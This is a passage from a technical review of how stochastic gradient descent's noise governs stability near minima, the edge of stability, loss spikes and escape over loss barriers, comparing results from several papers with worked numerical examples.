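These conditions involve every per-sample Hessian. Wu and colleagues replaced them with a limit on the sharpness of H alone, using the alignment factor μ = Tr(SG)/(2L‖G‖²). This factor is the cosine similarity between S and the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which equals 1 when they are proportional, multiplied by the size of S relative to 2L·G.

The proof is short. At an interpolating minimum with squared loss, G equals H, and the loss nearby is ½δᵀHδ.

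1. After one step, the expected loss is the loss that a full-batch step would reach plus a contribution from the noise, (η²/2)Tr(HC).
2. The full-batch part cannot be negative, so the expected loss is at least the noise contribution.
3. Since C = S/B, the definition of μ turns that contribution into (η²/B)·μ·‖H‖²·L.
4. If μ is at least μ₀ everywhere near the minimum, the expected loss after the step is at least η²μ₀‖H‖²/B times the loss before it.

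If this factor exceeds 1, the expected loss grows exponentially. A stable minimum must therefore satisfy

‖H‖ ≤ (1/η)√(B/μ₀)

For full-batch gradient descent, stability limits only the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which can be at most 2/η. A network with a million weights could have curvature 2/η in every direction, giving a Frobenius norm of 2,000/η, and still be stable. For SGD with B = 64 and μ₀ = 1, the Frobenius norm can be at most 8/η, however many weights the network has.

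The limit is most informative for small batches, because step 2 discards the full-batch part and that omission matters less when noise dominates. The limit also gets weaker as μ₀ gets smaller. In small networks that sorted handwritten digits into two groups, Wu and colleagues measured μ near 1, and in a convolutional network μ fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of weights grew more than a hundredfold. In larger networks trained on all of CIFAR-10, μ was about 0.1 for VGG-16 (a deep convolutional network) and about 0.01 for the ResNets.

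They trained these networks with η = 0.1 and B = 64, so the limit would be 80 for μ₀ = 1, about 250 for 0.1 and 800 for 0.01. A limit of 800 still allows 1,600 directions with a curvature of 20, the largest that gradient descent tolerates. The noise in VGG-16 had nearly the same shape as G, so its μ was low because the noise was small relative to the loss, not because it was in the wrong directions. With only two of the ten classes, μ rose to about 0.1 in all the networks.

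The Frobenius norms, estimated from random samples of 50 images, stayed below the limit and came close to it for VGG-16 and VGG-19. The norm hardly changed with the size of the network, while the trace of H grew considerably in the small networks. This is evidence that SGD controls the Frobenius norm rather than the trace at these batch sizes.

*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wu and Su, 2023) also gives a limit on the trace, Tr(H) ≤ 2/η. The limit is easy to derive for B = 1 if the output gradients of all examples have the same length. Each per-sample Hessian is ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ, and its square is then Tr(H) times itself. For a displacement δ from the minimum, the expected squared distance changes by −η(2 − η Tr(H))·δᵀHδ in one step, so it grows if Tr(H) exceeds 2/η. A limit this strong needs small batches, since full-batch stability depends only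 on the largest eigenvalue.

### How quickly SGD leaves, and in which direction

The same factor gives the speed of escape. If the Frobenius norm is twice the limit, the expected loss at least quadruples at every step, so ten steps raise it from one millionth to about 1 or more. Wu and colleagues tested this by letting gradient descent find a minimum and then switching to SGD with the same learning rate. In all four small models, SGD reached a region of high loss within ten steps. For VGG-19 and ResNet-110, they found the minimum with B = 64 and switched to B = 4, and the loss again grew exponentially.

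The escape is fast because the noise grows with the loss, so a push that raises the loss makes the next push larger. Wu and colleagues proved that if the noise instead has a fixed upper limit, and η is small enough for gradient descent to be stable, the expected loss grows at most in proportion to the number of steps.

The shape of the noise matters just as much. If a model has a million weights, with curvature 10 in ten directions and 0 in all others, noise with covariance S = 2L·H adds 100,000 times as much expected loss per step as isotropic noise with the same total variance, because isotropic noise mostly moves the weights in directions where the loss does not change.

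This argument requires a lower bound on μ. Wu and colleagues had proved one for linear networks, but only with unlimited data. Wang and Wu (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the proof to finite training sets with Gaussian inputs. In a linear model the output gradients are the inputs themselves, and μ is close to 1 if they all have nearly the same length, as high-dimensional Gaussian inputs do. The number of dimensions only has to be large compared with the logarithm of the number of examples.

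They proved a similar result for two-layer networks in which only the first layer learns. If the slope of the activation function always lies between α and β, then μ lies roughly between (α/β)² and (β/α)², whatever the network's width. For a leaky ReLU with slopes 0.5 and 1, the range is ¼ to 4. With slopes 0.1 and 1, it is 0.01 to 100, which is too wide to be informative. The result excludes the ordinary ReLU because its slope can be zero. These bounds hold for every setting of the weights, but SGD may visit only settings where the alignment is much better.

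Wang and Wu also measured alignment in a single direction v by the ratio of the noise variance along v to 2L·vᵀGv. They proved that this ratio stays between two constants for linear models with enough data. In experiments on CIFAR-10, it stayed in a narrow range for small networks but varied much more for ResNet-38 and VGG-13.

Directional alignment determines which directions SGD moves in when it leaves a minimum. Along an eigenvector with curvature hⱼ, the noise in each step adds squared displacement in proportion to hⱼ·L and loss in proportion to hⱼ²·L. Suppose one direction has curvature 10 and a thousand directions have curvature 1. The noise then adds ten times as much loss and a hundred times as much squared displacement in the thousand shallow directions combined as in the steep one. Gradient descent with η = 0.21 instead multiplies the displacement by −1.1 in the steep direction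 and by 0.79 in the others, so it leaves along the steep direction alone.

Wang and Wu proved this in general, up to constant factors. They also ran SGD 50 times from a sharp minimum of VGG-19 and of ResNet-110. SGD moved the weights substantially along flatter directions, whereas gradient descent left the minimum along much sharper ones.

"Flatter" here means less curved than the steepest directions. A direction with no curvature receives no noise in this model. The result also depends on having many moderately curved directions. The two-weight bowl with curvatures 10 and 0.1 has only one shallow direction, so SGD would leave it almost entirely along the steep one.

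### Training at the edge of stability

The discussion so far covers whether SGD stays at a given minimum, but the curvature also changes during training. The largest eigenvalue of H typically climbs to about 2/η with the full batch and settles somewhat lower with SGD. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, call the climb progressive sharpening and the plateau at 2/η the edge of stability. The loss keeps falling there, though unevenly. Smaller batches lower the SGD plateau further, and Cohen and colleagues left open the right measure of stability for SGD.

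Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, proposed a measure they call Batch Sharpness. If g is the gradient of a batch and H_b its Hessian, then

Batch Sharpness = (average of gᵀH_b g) / (average of ‖g‖²)

A step of −ηg changes the loss on the batch that produced g by about −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀH_b g, where H_b is the Hessian of that batch's loss. The average change is negative exactly when Batch Sharpness, the average of gᵀH_b g divided by the average of ‖g‖², is below 2/η. "Edge of Stochastic Stability" trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a ResNet with squared loss, mostly on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Batch Sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there for every batch size tested, while the largest eigenvalue of the full-batch Hessian H levelled off below 2/η.

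They also raised η or reduced B in the middle of training. Either change caused a spike in the loss, after which Batch Sharpness returned to 2/η. The largest eigenvalue was below 2/η both before and after the change, so it could not have caused the spike.

In the example with curvatures 0 and 2, only the examples with curvature 2 have a gradient, so Batch Sharpness is 2 although h is 1. It reaches 2/η at η = 1, which is exactly the mean-square threshold. But the two conditions do not always coincide. With curvatures 1 and 3, Batch Sharpness is 2.8 and reaches 2/η at η = 0.71, while the expected squared distance keeps shrinking up to η = 0.8. Andreyev and Beneventano's theorem allows for this gap because it guarantees instability only when Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η by some margin. In experiments on real networks, Batch Sharpness stays close to 2/η, which this theory does not fully explain.

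Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, asked why the largest eigenvalue settles where it does. They follow the displacement x along the steepest direction and the amount y by which the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. Two effects act on y:

- Training pushes the curvature up at a rate p (progressive sharpening).
- Oscillation along the steepest direction pushes it down at a rate rx²/2, because the third derivative of the loss moves the weights towards lower curvature.

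These balance when the average of x² is 2p/r. Each step also turns x into −(1 + ηy)x plus noise with variance η²c, where c is the variance of the batch gradient along the steepest direction. For x² to stay at its average, the factor (1 + ηy)² must be slightly below 1 to make room for the noise, which gives

y ≈ −ηrc/(4p)

The gap is proportional to c, so noise concentrated in steep directions lowers the curvature more than isotropic noise of the same total size. In a fully connected network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01 (so 2/η = 200), the largest eigenvalue settled at 207.8 with the full batch and at 190.8 with B = 50. In a convolutional network, the values were 202 and 131.

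The formula predicts that the gap shrinks as 1/B, and Liao and colleagues measured an exponent of −1.27 in the fully connected network. Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law across their networks. They also report that adding Gaussian noise to gradient descent didn't lower the largest eigenvalue as SGD does, and conclude that the variation of the Hessian between batches is essential. Liao and colleagues' formula contains only the variance of the gradient, so it predicts that Gaussian noise with the right variance along the steepest direction would be enough. The experiment doesn't settle whether it would, because the Gaussian noise that Andreyev and Beneventano describe is either isotropic or keeps only the diagonal of the covariance, and so may not have the right variance along that direction.

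Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, that with momentum the plateau of Batch Sharpness depends on the batch size.

### Language models

Two groups tested for the edge of stability in language models in 2026 and disagree about small batches. Both used versions of Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, and measured curvature after this rescaling. Both froze training at a checkpoint, replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, and tested which settings made the optimiser diverge on it.

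Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 checkpoints of models with up to 787 million weights. At many checkpoints, a learning rate slightly above the one in use made the approximation diverge. But training left the edge of stability after a large enough cut in the learning rate, and below a certain batch size the approximation stayed stable at every learning rate they tried.

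Meterez and colleagues varied η and B by factors from ¼ to 4 on a model with 150 million weights. With 1,024 sequences per batch, they found the same edge as in full-batch gradient descent. With 1 or 64 sequences, training was at an edge dominated by noise, where reducing the batch size could also cause divergence. They conclude that most language-model training takes place at the edge, whatever the batch size.

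Meterez and colleagues point out that Cai and colleagues varied only η and so could not distinguish instability caused by large steps from instability caused by noise. That does not explain the disagreement, because under the mean-square condition a larger η causes divergence at either kind of edge. Other differences in procedure might matter. Meterez and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size, while Cai and colleagues adjusted it by a scaling rule, which could have left their small-batch runs further from the edge. Meterez and colleagues also removed the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature, and nearly every setting diverged when those sequences were kept.

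### Loss spikes

On a quadratic loss an unstable run diverges, but real training usually recovers and continues. Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out how in a model small enough to solve. It is a linear network with one input, one hidden layer of n units and a batch size of 1, and all its labels are zero. Its output is f times the input s. The curvature of the loss on that example at the minimum is ks², where k is the average over hidden units of the sum of their two squared weights. A step on input s changes f and k as follows:

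f → (1 − ηks² + η²s⁴f²/n)·f

k → k − (ηf²s²/n)(4 − ηks²)

While f² is much smaller than n/η, k hardly changes, and each step multiplies f by 1 − ηks², as in the one-weight model. Once f² is comparable to n/η, k falls quickly, which makes the steps stable again and ends the spike. The weights then settle in a flatter region.

If the largest value of ηks² in the training set is below 2, no step can increase |f|, so there are no spikes. If it is between 2 and 4, whether a spike happens depends on the average of log|1 − ηks²|, the quantity that defines Lyapunov stability. If this average is positive, a spike is almost certain. If it is negative, |f| typically shrinks, but it still grows by a factor M with probability roughly M^(−ϑ), where ϑ is the positive number for which the average of |1 − ηks²|^ϑ equals 1.

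In the earlier example with curvatures 0 and 2, the average logarithm is positive whenever η is between 1 and 2, so a spike is almost certain. In the example with curvatures 1 and 3, at η = 1, the average logarithm is negative and ϑ is 1, so |f| grows a thousandfold in about one run in a thousand. At η = 0.7, ϑ is about 7.3, and the probability of the same growth is around 10⁻²². The expected square of f grows only if ϑ is below 2, so a minimum can be stable in the mean-square sense and still produce rare spikes.

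Such probabilities can matter even in very wide networks, where a spike has to grow larger before the curvature changes. In one of Gess and Heydecker's examples, the probability is still about 0.25 at n = 10¹². They proved that, apart from exponentially unlikely events, k can fall substantially in this model only through large spikes.

The result does not fully hold for ReLU networks, even small ones, because positive and negative inputs have separate curvatures and a spike can lower one while raising the other.

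### Limits of the linear analysis

Linear stability analysis replaces the loss with its quadratic approximation, which can wrongly predict either stability or instability. Cai and colleagues found that the Hessians of their language models always had some negative eigenvalues, usually less than a tenth as large as the largest positive one. Along the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, training on the approximation diverges at every learning rate, although real training remains stable. They therefore had to cancel the negative curvature before testing for the edge of stability.

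Meterez and colleagues avoided negative eigenvalues by using the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has none. From checkpoints at 80% of training or later, their quadratic model predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for the next 5–10% of the training budget. This accuracy lasted for at most 1.9% of the budget when they started from checkpoints in the first half of training. A stability condition measured early therefore describes only a short part of training.

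The Frobenius limit also needs squared loss and interpolation, since its proof uses the formula for squared-loss noise and sets G equal to H. The mean-square condition is more general because it depends only on the batch Hessians. Mulayoff and Michaeli showed that it also applies to minima that do not fit every example, though the weights then keep fluctuating within a bounded distance of the minimum instead of converging. With cross-entropy and separately fitted labels there is no finite minimum, so the condition can only describe the region that training is passing through.

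Linear stability determines which minima SGD cannot stay in, but it does not rank the others. At η = 0.5 and B = 1, a minimum with per-sample curvatures of 0 and 2 is stable, and so is one where every example has curvature 0.01. The linear analysis gives no reason for SGD to move from the sharper minimum to the flatter one.

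## How does SGD cross a barrier out of a sharp minimum?

SGD can leave even a stable minimum, because noisy steps occasionally add up in one direction and carry the weights up the side of the valley and into another one. The easiest way out usually leads over a saddle point, where the loss is highest along the path and lowest in every other direction. The height of the saddle above the minimum is the loss barrier, ΔL. Theories of barrier crossing differ on how much easier it is to leave a sharp minimum than a flat one, mainly because they make different assumptions about the noise on the way up.

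### The rise in loss just after the start

Zhu and colleagues studied how fast the noise raises the loss, without modelling a barrier. They started the SDE at the minimum of a quadratic loss and defined the escaping efficiency as the average rise in loss after a short time t.

Along an eigenvector of H with curvature h and noise variance c, the variance of the weights grows from zero to V = ηc(1 − e^(−2ht))/(2h) after time t. The loss from this direction is ½hV, which is (ηc/4)(1 − e^(−2ht)). Write Σ = ηC for the covariance of the SDE's random term. Adding up all directions gives

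average rise = ¼ Tr((I − e^(−2Ht))Σ) ≈ (t/2)·Tr(HΣ)

The approximation holds while t is much shorter than 1/h in every direction.

Tr(HΣ) is the sum, over all directions, of the noise variance times the curvature. For a fixed total variance, noise therefore raises the loss faster if more of it lies in steep directions, and fastest if all of it lies in the steepest one. The shape of the noise makes no difference if the curvature is the same in every direction. In a network with D weights, isotropic noise puts only 1/D of its variance in the steepest direction. Zhu and colleagues proved that aligned noise can raise the loss faster than isotropic noise with the same total variance by a factor of order D^(2d−1), if all but a few curvatures are below the largest divided by D^d. With 10,000 weights and d = ¾, the factor is about 100. They state the result for every d above ½, but it cannot hold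 above d = 1, because the factor can never exceed D.

The advantage disappears with time. In the long run, the average rise is Tr(Σ)/4 for noise of any shape, as in the two-weight bowl. For a bowl with one direction of curvature 10 and 99 of curvature 0.1, with η = 0.01, the table gives the average rise as a percentage of its long-run value.

| Steps | Noise proportional to H | Isotropic noise | Ratio |
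|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 0.38% | 24 |
| 100 | 59% | 19% | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 87% | 1.1 |
| Long run | 100% | 100% | 1 |

A fast rise in the average loss also does not guarantee escape. Zhu and colleagues link the two through Markov's inequality, which gives only an upper bound on the probability of escape. The probability that the loss has risen by at least δ is at most the average rise divided by δ.

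### Which kinds of noise escaped

To test the idea, Zhu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with 11,330 weights on 1,200 Fashion-MNIST images, 200 of which had random labels. They ran full-batch gradient descent for 3,000 steps, until the network classified every training image correctly and the loss was nearly zero. They then continued with η = 0.07, using either SGD (B = 20) or full-batch gradient descent plus artificial noise. They reported the following final test accuracies.

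| Noise | Left the minimum | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66.2% |
| Isotropic, size tuned for the best result | No | 66.3% |
| Isotropic, same total variance as SGD | No | 66.2% |
| SGD's variance for each weight, without correlations | No | 66.4% |
| SGD's covariance, 20 leading directions only | Yes | 68.8% |
| Proportional to H, 20 steepest directions only | Yes | 68.7% |
| Steepest direction of H only | Yes | 68.9% |
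| SGD itself | Yes | 68.8% |

Noise without correlations gives each weight the same variance as SGD does, yet the network did not escape the sharp minimum. The steep directions of H are combinations of many weights, and noise reaches them efficiently only if those weights move together. The two noises built from H may not match the size of SGD's noise exactly, because the appendix describes a simplified scaling that avoided tuning.

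The networks that escaped also ended in flatter regions, as measured by the average rise in loss after a small random change to all the weights. Near a minimum, this average rise is proportional to the trace of H. VGG-11 gave similar results on CIFAR-10 and on a set of house-number photographs, although it was too large to test with the noises built from H or from the leading directions of C.

These experiments do not show that the weights crossed a barrier. The successful runs left the minimum within the first 50 steps, which could also happen if the minimum were unstable. Zhu and colleagues found that Tr(HΣ) fell by a factor of about ten million during the SGD run, and took this as a sign that SGD had reached a minimum it could hardly leave. But Σ goes to zero when a network fits every example, so the fall does not measure flatness alone.

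### Kramers' escape problem

A theory of rare crossings has to take the barrier into account. In 1940, the physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how long a particle takes to leave an energy well when its surroundings jostle it at random. In the version for SGD, the weights take the place of the particle and the loss takes the place of the energy.

Take one weight with constant noise variance c, and call T = ηc/2 the temperature. In the long run, the SDE visits a point with loss L with a probability density proportional to e^(−L/T), so it is at the top of the barrier e^(−ΔL/T) times as often as at the bottom. Let h_a be the curvature at the minimum and h_b the size of the downward curvature at the top. If T is much smaller than ΔL, the average escape time is

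τ = (2π/√(h_a h_b)) · e^(ΔL/T)

τ is time in the SDE, so the number of SGD steps is τ/η. The noise affects τ almost entirely through the exponent. At ΔL/T = 10 the exponential factor is about 22,000, and doubling the noise variance reduces it to 148.

With many weights and isotropic noise, the formula becomes

τ = (2π/h_b) · √(|det H_b| / det H_a) · e^(ΔL/T)

where det is the product of all the eigenvalues, H_a and H_b are the Hessians at the minimum and the saddle, and h_b is now the size of the one negative eigenvalue of H_b. Making the minimum ten times sharper in one direction shortens escape by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Xie and colleagues therefore describe the preference for flat minima under isotropic noise as only polynomial. A polynomial preference can still be strong, however. If the minimum is ten times sharper in 100 directions, the factor is 10⁵⁰.

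Jastrzębski and colleagues worked out the long-run odds of finding the weights in one of two valleys when the noise is isotropic and weak. Apart from a constant in their definition of the temperature, the result is

P₁/P₂ = √(det H₂/det H₁) · e^((L₂ − L₁)/T)

The temperature is proportional to η/B. A higher η/B makes the difference in loss between the two minima matter less, so width matters more. If both minima have the same loss, the odds of SGD being in one rather than the other don't depend on η/B. Jastrzębski and colleagues note that reaching these odds takes exponentially long, so the result does not carry over directly to practical training.

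In their experiments, learning curves at equal η/B nearly coincided, even when they varied η or B cyclically during training. When they increased B from 50, scaling η with B reproduced the small-batch curve better than scaling it with √B. Any SDE with C = S/B predicts the same behaviour, so these results are not specific evidence for barrier crossing.

In practice, gradient noise varies during the climb out of a minimum. For one weight, Kramers' exponent is then a sum over short stretches of the climb, where each term is the rise in loss divided by the temperature there. If the barrier is 1, and the temperature is 0.1 over the lower half of the barrier and 0.2 over the upper half, the exponent is 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. Theories of SGD differ in the temperatures they assign to the climb.

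### Noise proportional to curvature

Xie and colleagues assumed C = H/B. The temperature along the escape direction is then ηh_a/(2B) near the minimum and ηh_b/(2B) near the saddle. Their proof uses the first temperature for a fraction s of the climb and the second for the rest, which gives

τ = (2π/h_b) · exp[(2BΔL/η) · (s/h_a + (1 − s)/h_b)]

The curvatures in the other directions drop out because noise proportional to H spreads the weights equally far in every direction. The relevant sharpness is the curvature along the escape path, which need not be the largest eigenvalue or the trace of H.

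Suppose 2BΔL/η = 10, s = ½ and h_b = 1. The exponent in the escape time is 10 when h_a = 1 and 5.5 when h_a = 10, so SGD escapes the sharper minimum e^4.5 ≈ 90 times sooner. With constant noise and one weight, it would escape 3.2 times sooner. If the two valleys share this saddle, SGD spends about 99% of its time in the flatter one in the long run.

Raising h_a further, from 10 to 100, shortens escape by only another factor of 1.6, because the upper half of the barrier is as hard to climb as before. Lowering h_a from 1 to 0.1 lengthens escape by a factor of e^45, or about 3 × 10¹⁹. Doubling the batch size at h_a = 1 raises the exponent from 10 to 20, which makes escape 22,000 times slower. Xie and colleagues used this slowdown to explain why large-batch training can get stuck near sharp minima.

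### What the tests measured

Xie and colleagues simulated 100 escapes for each setting, first on the ten-dimensional Styblinski–Tang function, a standard test function with several minima. They then did the same for networks with one hidden layer of ten units, trained on four small datasets. In both cases the logarithm of the escape time grew linearly with B, 1/η and 1/k, where k measures sharpness. With artificial isotropic noise, the escape rate grew only in proportion to k.

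The sharpness test adds little to the learning-rate test. It makes a minimum k times sharper by replacing the loss f(w) with f(√k·w). In terms of the variable √k·w, one SGD step with learning rate η on the rescaled loss is the same as one step with learning rate kη on the original loss. Both tests therefore change the same quantity, provided the valley's boundary shrinks to match. The rescaling also multiplies the noise covariance and the Hessian by the same factor k, whereas two minima of a real network can differ in curvature without differing in noise to the same extent.

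The network tests had no identified barrier either. A run counted as an escape when any weight had moved more than 0.05 from its starting value. Even in a single quadratic bowl, which has no saddle, the time until a weight moves that far grows exponentially with B/η when the noise is weak. The tests therefore support an exponential dependence of escape time on the noise, but they don't show that the weights crossed a saddle.

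### The assumptions behind the exponential formula

The formula requires the weights to explore the whole valley before they leave it, a condition Xie and colleagues call quasi-equilibrium. It also requires low temperature and a single most likely path. The last condition is easy to relax, because the escape rates of several paths add up, but the other two are more restrictive.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the low-temperature condition holds when the exponent is above about 6. With η = 0.01, B = 128 and curvature 10 at both the minimum and the saddle, a barrier of 0.0025 gives an exponent of 6.4 and an escape after about 38,000 steps. Doubling the barrier to 0.005 raises the escape time to about 23 million steps. At a given setting, the formula therefore describes only a narrow range of barriers that SGD can cross during a normal training run, because it does not apply to lower barriers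 and SGD practically never crosses higher ones.

The assumption about the noise between the minimum and the saddle is also a problem. The curvature along the path is positive at the minimum and negative at the saddle, so it is zero somewhere in between. If the noise variance were proportional to the size of the curvature everywhere, there would be no noise at that point, but the slope would still push the weights back, so the SDE could never get across. The formula avoids this by treating the noise as constant in each of two segments, but then it depends on noise in a region that C = H/B does not describe.

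### Noise proportional to the loss

Mori and colleagues used C ≈ 2L·H/B, their approximation for squared loss, which, unlike C = H/B, gives no noise at zero loss. They fixed H at its value at the minimum, so the temperature rises with the loss as the weights move up the barrier.

They simplified the problem by changing the clock. In the new time, which runs fast where the loss is high and slowly where it is low, the noise has constant strength, and the weights move down the slope of log L instead of L. Kramers' method then applies to the landscape of log L. With L_a and L_b for the loss at the minimum and at the saddle, the escape time is

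τ ≈ (2π/√(h_a h_b)) · (L_b/L_a)^(B/(ηh_a) + 1 − n/2)

Here n is the number of directions with substantial curvature at the minimum. Mori and colleagues assume that the weights move only in these directions.

The escape time now depends on the ratio of the two losses, not their difference. With η = 0.01, B = 1, h_a = 20 and n = 2, the power is 5. If the loss is 0.01 at the minimum and 0.02 at the saddle, the ratio is 2 and the second factor is 32. If the loss at the minimum is 0.0001 and the barrier is still 0.01 high, the ratio is 101 and the second factor is about 10¹⁰. If the loss at the minimum is zero, the escape time is infinite, as expected.

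The table compares the main exponents, for noise that is constant, proportional to curvature or proportional to the loss.

| Noise variance along the way out | Exponent in the escape time |
|---|---|
| Constant, c | 2ΔL/(ηc) |
| h_a/B near the minimum, h_b/B near the saddle | (2BΔL/η)·(s/h_a + (1 − s)/h_b) |
| 2L·h_a/B | (B/(ηh_a))·ln(L_b/L_a) |

If the barrier height ΔL is small compared with L_a, ln(L_b/L_a) is approximately ΔL/L_a, so the exponent is again proportional to ΔL. The difference between the logarithm and this linear approximation matters most for minima that fit the training data nearly perfectly, where L_a is close to zero.

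Each additional steep direction also lowers the power by ½, so the weights leave a minimum with many steep directions sooner. In the example, the power reaches zero at n = 12, and Mori and colleagues conclude that minima with more steep directions than this are unstable. If all n directions have the same curvature h and B is 1, their condition for stability is that the trace of H is below 2/η + 2h, which is close to the trace limit of 2/η from linear stability analysis.

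The proof treats log L as a sum of separate functions, one for each direction. This is not exact even for a quadratic bowl, where L is such a sum but log L is not. Tests nevertheless support the formula in simple cases. Mori and colleagues ran SGD on a linear regression and measured how long the loss took to exceed a chosen multiple of its minimum. This time grew as a power of the multiple, and the exponent matched the prediction for different numbers of inputs.

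They then trained a network with one hidden layer of ten units to separate even from odd digits, and again found a power law. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 95.6. The number of steep directions, n, was harder to determine because the eigenvalues fall off gradually. They estimated n at about 10, a second method gave 12.7, and the measured times matched the theory at n = 9. The form of the law is therefore better supported than its predicted power, which depends partly on a fitted number.

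Neither test included a saddle, because linear regression has only one minimum and the network's run ended when the loss passed a threshold. The formula also applies only to squared loss. With cross-entropy, the noise was proportional to the square of the loss late in training, so the exponent might instead be proportional to 1/L_a − 1/L_b, which would make minima with low loss even harder to leave.

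### A test on delayed learning

All these formulas predict that the logarithm of the escape time grows roughly linearly with B/η. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this prediction on a model with real barriers. Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data long after the training loss has levelled off. They propose that during the delay the network is stuck in a poor minimum, until gradient noise carries it over a barrier.

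The model is a linear network with three layers and 170 weights. The data contain two patterns to learn, and the loss includes a penalty on large weights. For the network to learn a pattern, all three layers have to grow together, and at first the penalty rises faster than the fit improves. A network that ignores a pattern can therefore be at a local minimum. Networks that started from random weights learned both patterns in about 10 epochs, but networks that started in the minimum where only one pattern is learned took about 5,500.

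Ersoy and Wiesner then measured the escape time at five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, with 50 runs for each. The logarithm of the time was close to linear in B/η, with R² = 0.991. But B was 64 throughout, so they tested only the dependence on 1/η, not on B/η. They also counted time in epochs, and the same time in the SDE takes ten times as many epochs at a tenfold smaller learning rate. This adds to the slope of the line even without a barrier.

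The slope corresponded to a barrier of 0.15, but Ersoy and Wiesner calculated a barrier of 0.003 along the lowest path. Solving their published equations at these settings gives about 0.03, which is still five times too small. They attribute the gap to the many directions around the path, but in Kramers' formula those directions change only the factor in front of the exponential, so they should shift the line without changing its slope. A simpler explanation may be that they overestimated the temperature by using the total gradient noise, since the noise along the escape path may be much weaker.

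In another experiment, the network trained on only 25 examples, and its error on new data stayed high for about 1,500 epochs before it fell sharply, as in grokking. The reported batch size was 64, so unless the batches contained repeated examples, each one was the entire training set and there was no gradient noise to drive the escape.

### Early hopping and freezing

The exponential formulas imply that SGD crosses barriers often only while they are low compared with the noise, which is most likely early in training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, looked for the point at which crossings stop.

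They trained a fully connected network on MNIST with η = 0.05 and B = 50, and saved the weights at many points during training. From each saved point they continued with full-batch gradient descent, which has no gradient noise and so descends into the nearest valley. Each endpoint shows which valley SGD was in when those weights were saved.

Branches that started later ended at flatter points (those with a smaller geometric mean of the ten largest eigenvalues of H) with lower test loss. In 20 repeated runs, flatness and test loss both improved up to a certain time and changed less after it. Flatness also increased during gradient descent itself, partly because a ReLU network can shift weight between layers without changing its outputs. Yang and colleagues argue that this affects all branches similarly and does not explain why the later ones ended flatter.

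To find out when the choice of valley was final, they compared the test images that two endpoints misclassified. The similarity is the number of images that both get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. For example, if one endpoint makes 20 errors and another 25, with 15 in common, the similarity is 15/30 = 0.5. The freezing time is the earliest time after which all branches end at highly similar points. It usually came by the time the network classified every training image correctly.

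Yang and colleagues repeated this for learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting. They measured the freezing time in SDE time, which is η times the number of steps, and found that it increased with η/B. Stronger noise also led to endpoints that were further apart and flatter on average. Test accuracy hardly varied on this easy task.

A model with two equally deep valleys, one flatter than the other, shows why later freezing might favour flat minima. As training proceeds, the barrier between them rises and both valleys become flatter. The noise is proportional to the curvature H, and each valley keeps its parabolic shape up to the ridge, so the noise does not vanish on the way up.

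In this model, stronger noise speeds up escape from both valleys but, at a fixed barrier, weakens the preference for the flatter one. Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 2, the barrier is 0.5 and the temperature is 0.05 times the curvature. The escape exponents are then 10 for the flatter valley and 5 for the sharper one, so apart from a prefactor the weights stay e⁵ ≈ 148 times longer in the flatter valley. Doubling the noise halves both exponents and reduces this ratio to e^2.5 ≈ 12.

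But the barrier grows, and with twice the noise, hopping continues until it is about twice as high, which restores the lost advantage. A small gain remains because stronger noise also makes the odds change more slowly, so hopping keeps up with them for longer. In the approximate theory of Yang and colleagues, if hopping freezes at a barrier of 0.5 under the weaker noise, it freezes at about 1.07 under the stronger noise, where the advantage is e^5.35 ≈ 210. In their simulations, the probability of ending in the flatter valley also rose with both η and noise strength.

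Yang and colleagues present this as an alternative to dynamic instability, because the preference arises even when both valleys are stable. That is true of the model, but for the trained networks they varied η by a factor of 50, and the results do not show that every valley was stable at the larger learning rates.

The branching experiment also does not show whether SGD crossed barriers between the valleys. Yang and colleagues found barriers when they interpolated between the endpoints of separate runs, but other paths between those endpoints may avoid the barriers. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which nearly flat paths connected the minima of deep networks. They neglect movement along such paths because C = H/B implies no noise in directions without curvature. If SGD can move along the paths by other means, branches could end at different and progressively flatter points without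 crossing a barrier.

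## Does noise move weights towards flatter points of a valley?

SGD can also change sharpness without crossing a barrier. A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the data in infinitely many ways, and these exact fits form connected valleys. For example, if a network with a million weights and one output fits 50,000 examples exactly, and the output gradients of the examples are linearly independent, the nearby exact fits form a surface with 950,000 dimensions (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021, *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*). The loss is zero everywhere on this surface, but the steepness of the valley walls can vary.

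Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks*, looked for such valleys in two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. From many points along each SGD run, they continued with full-batch gradient descent until the training loss was below about 0.005. They checked the loss along straight lines between successive endpoints and added intermediate points where it rose. The resulting paths had 2,700 and 4,020 endpoints. After the first few epochs, the training loss stayed close to zero along each path, while the validation loss varied. SGD therefore seems to have spent most of training in one connected valley.

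### The drift in a valley with two weights

Take the loss

L(u, v) = ½ h(u) v²

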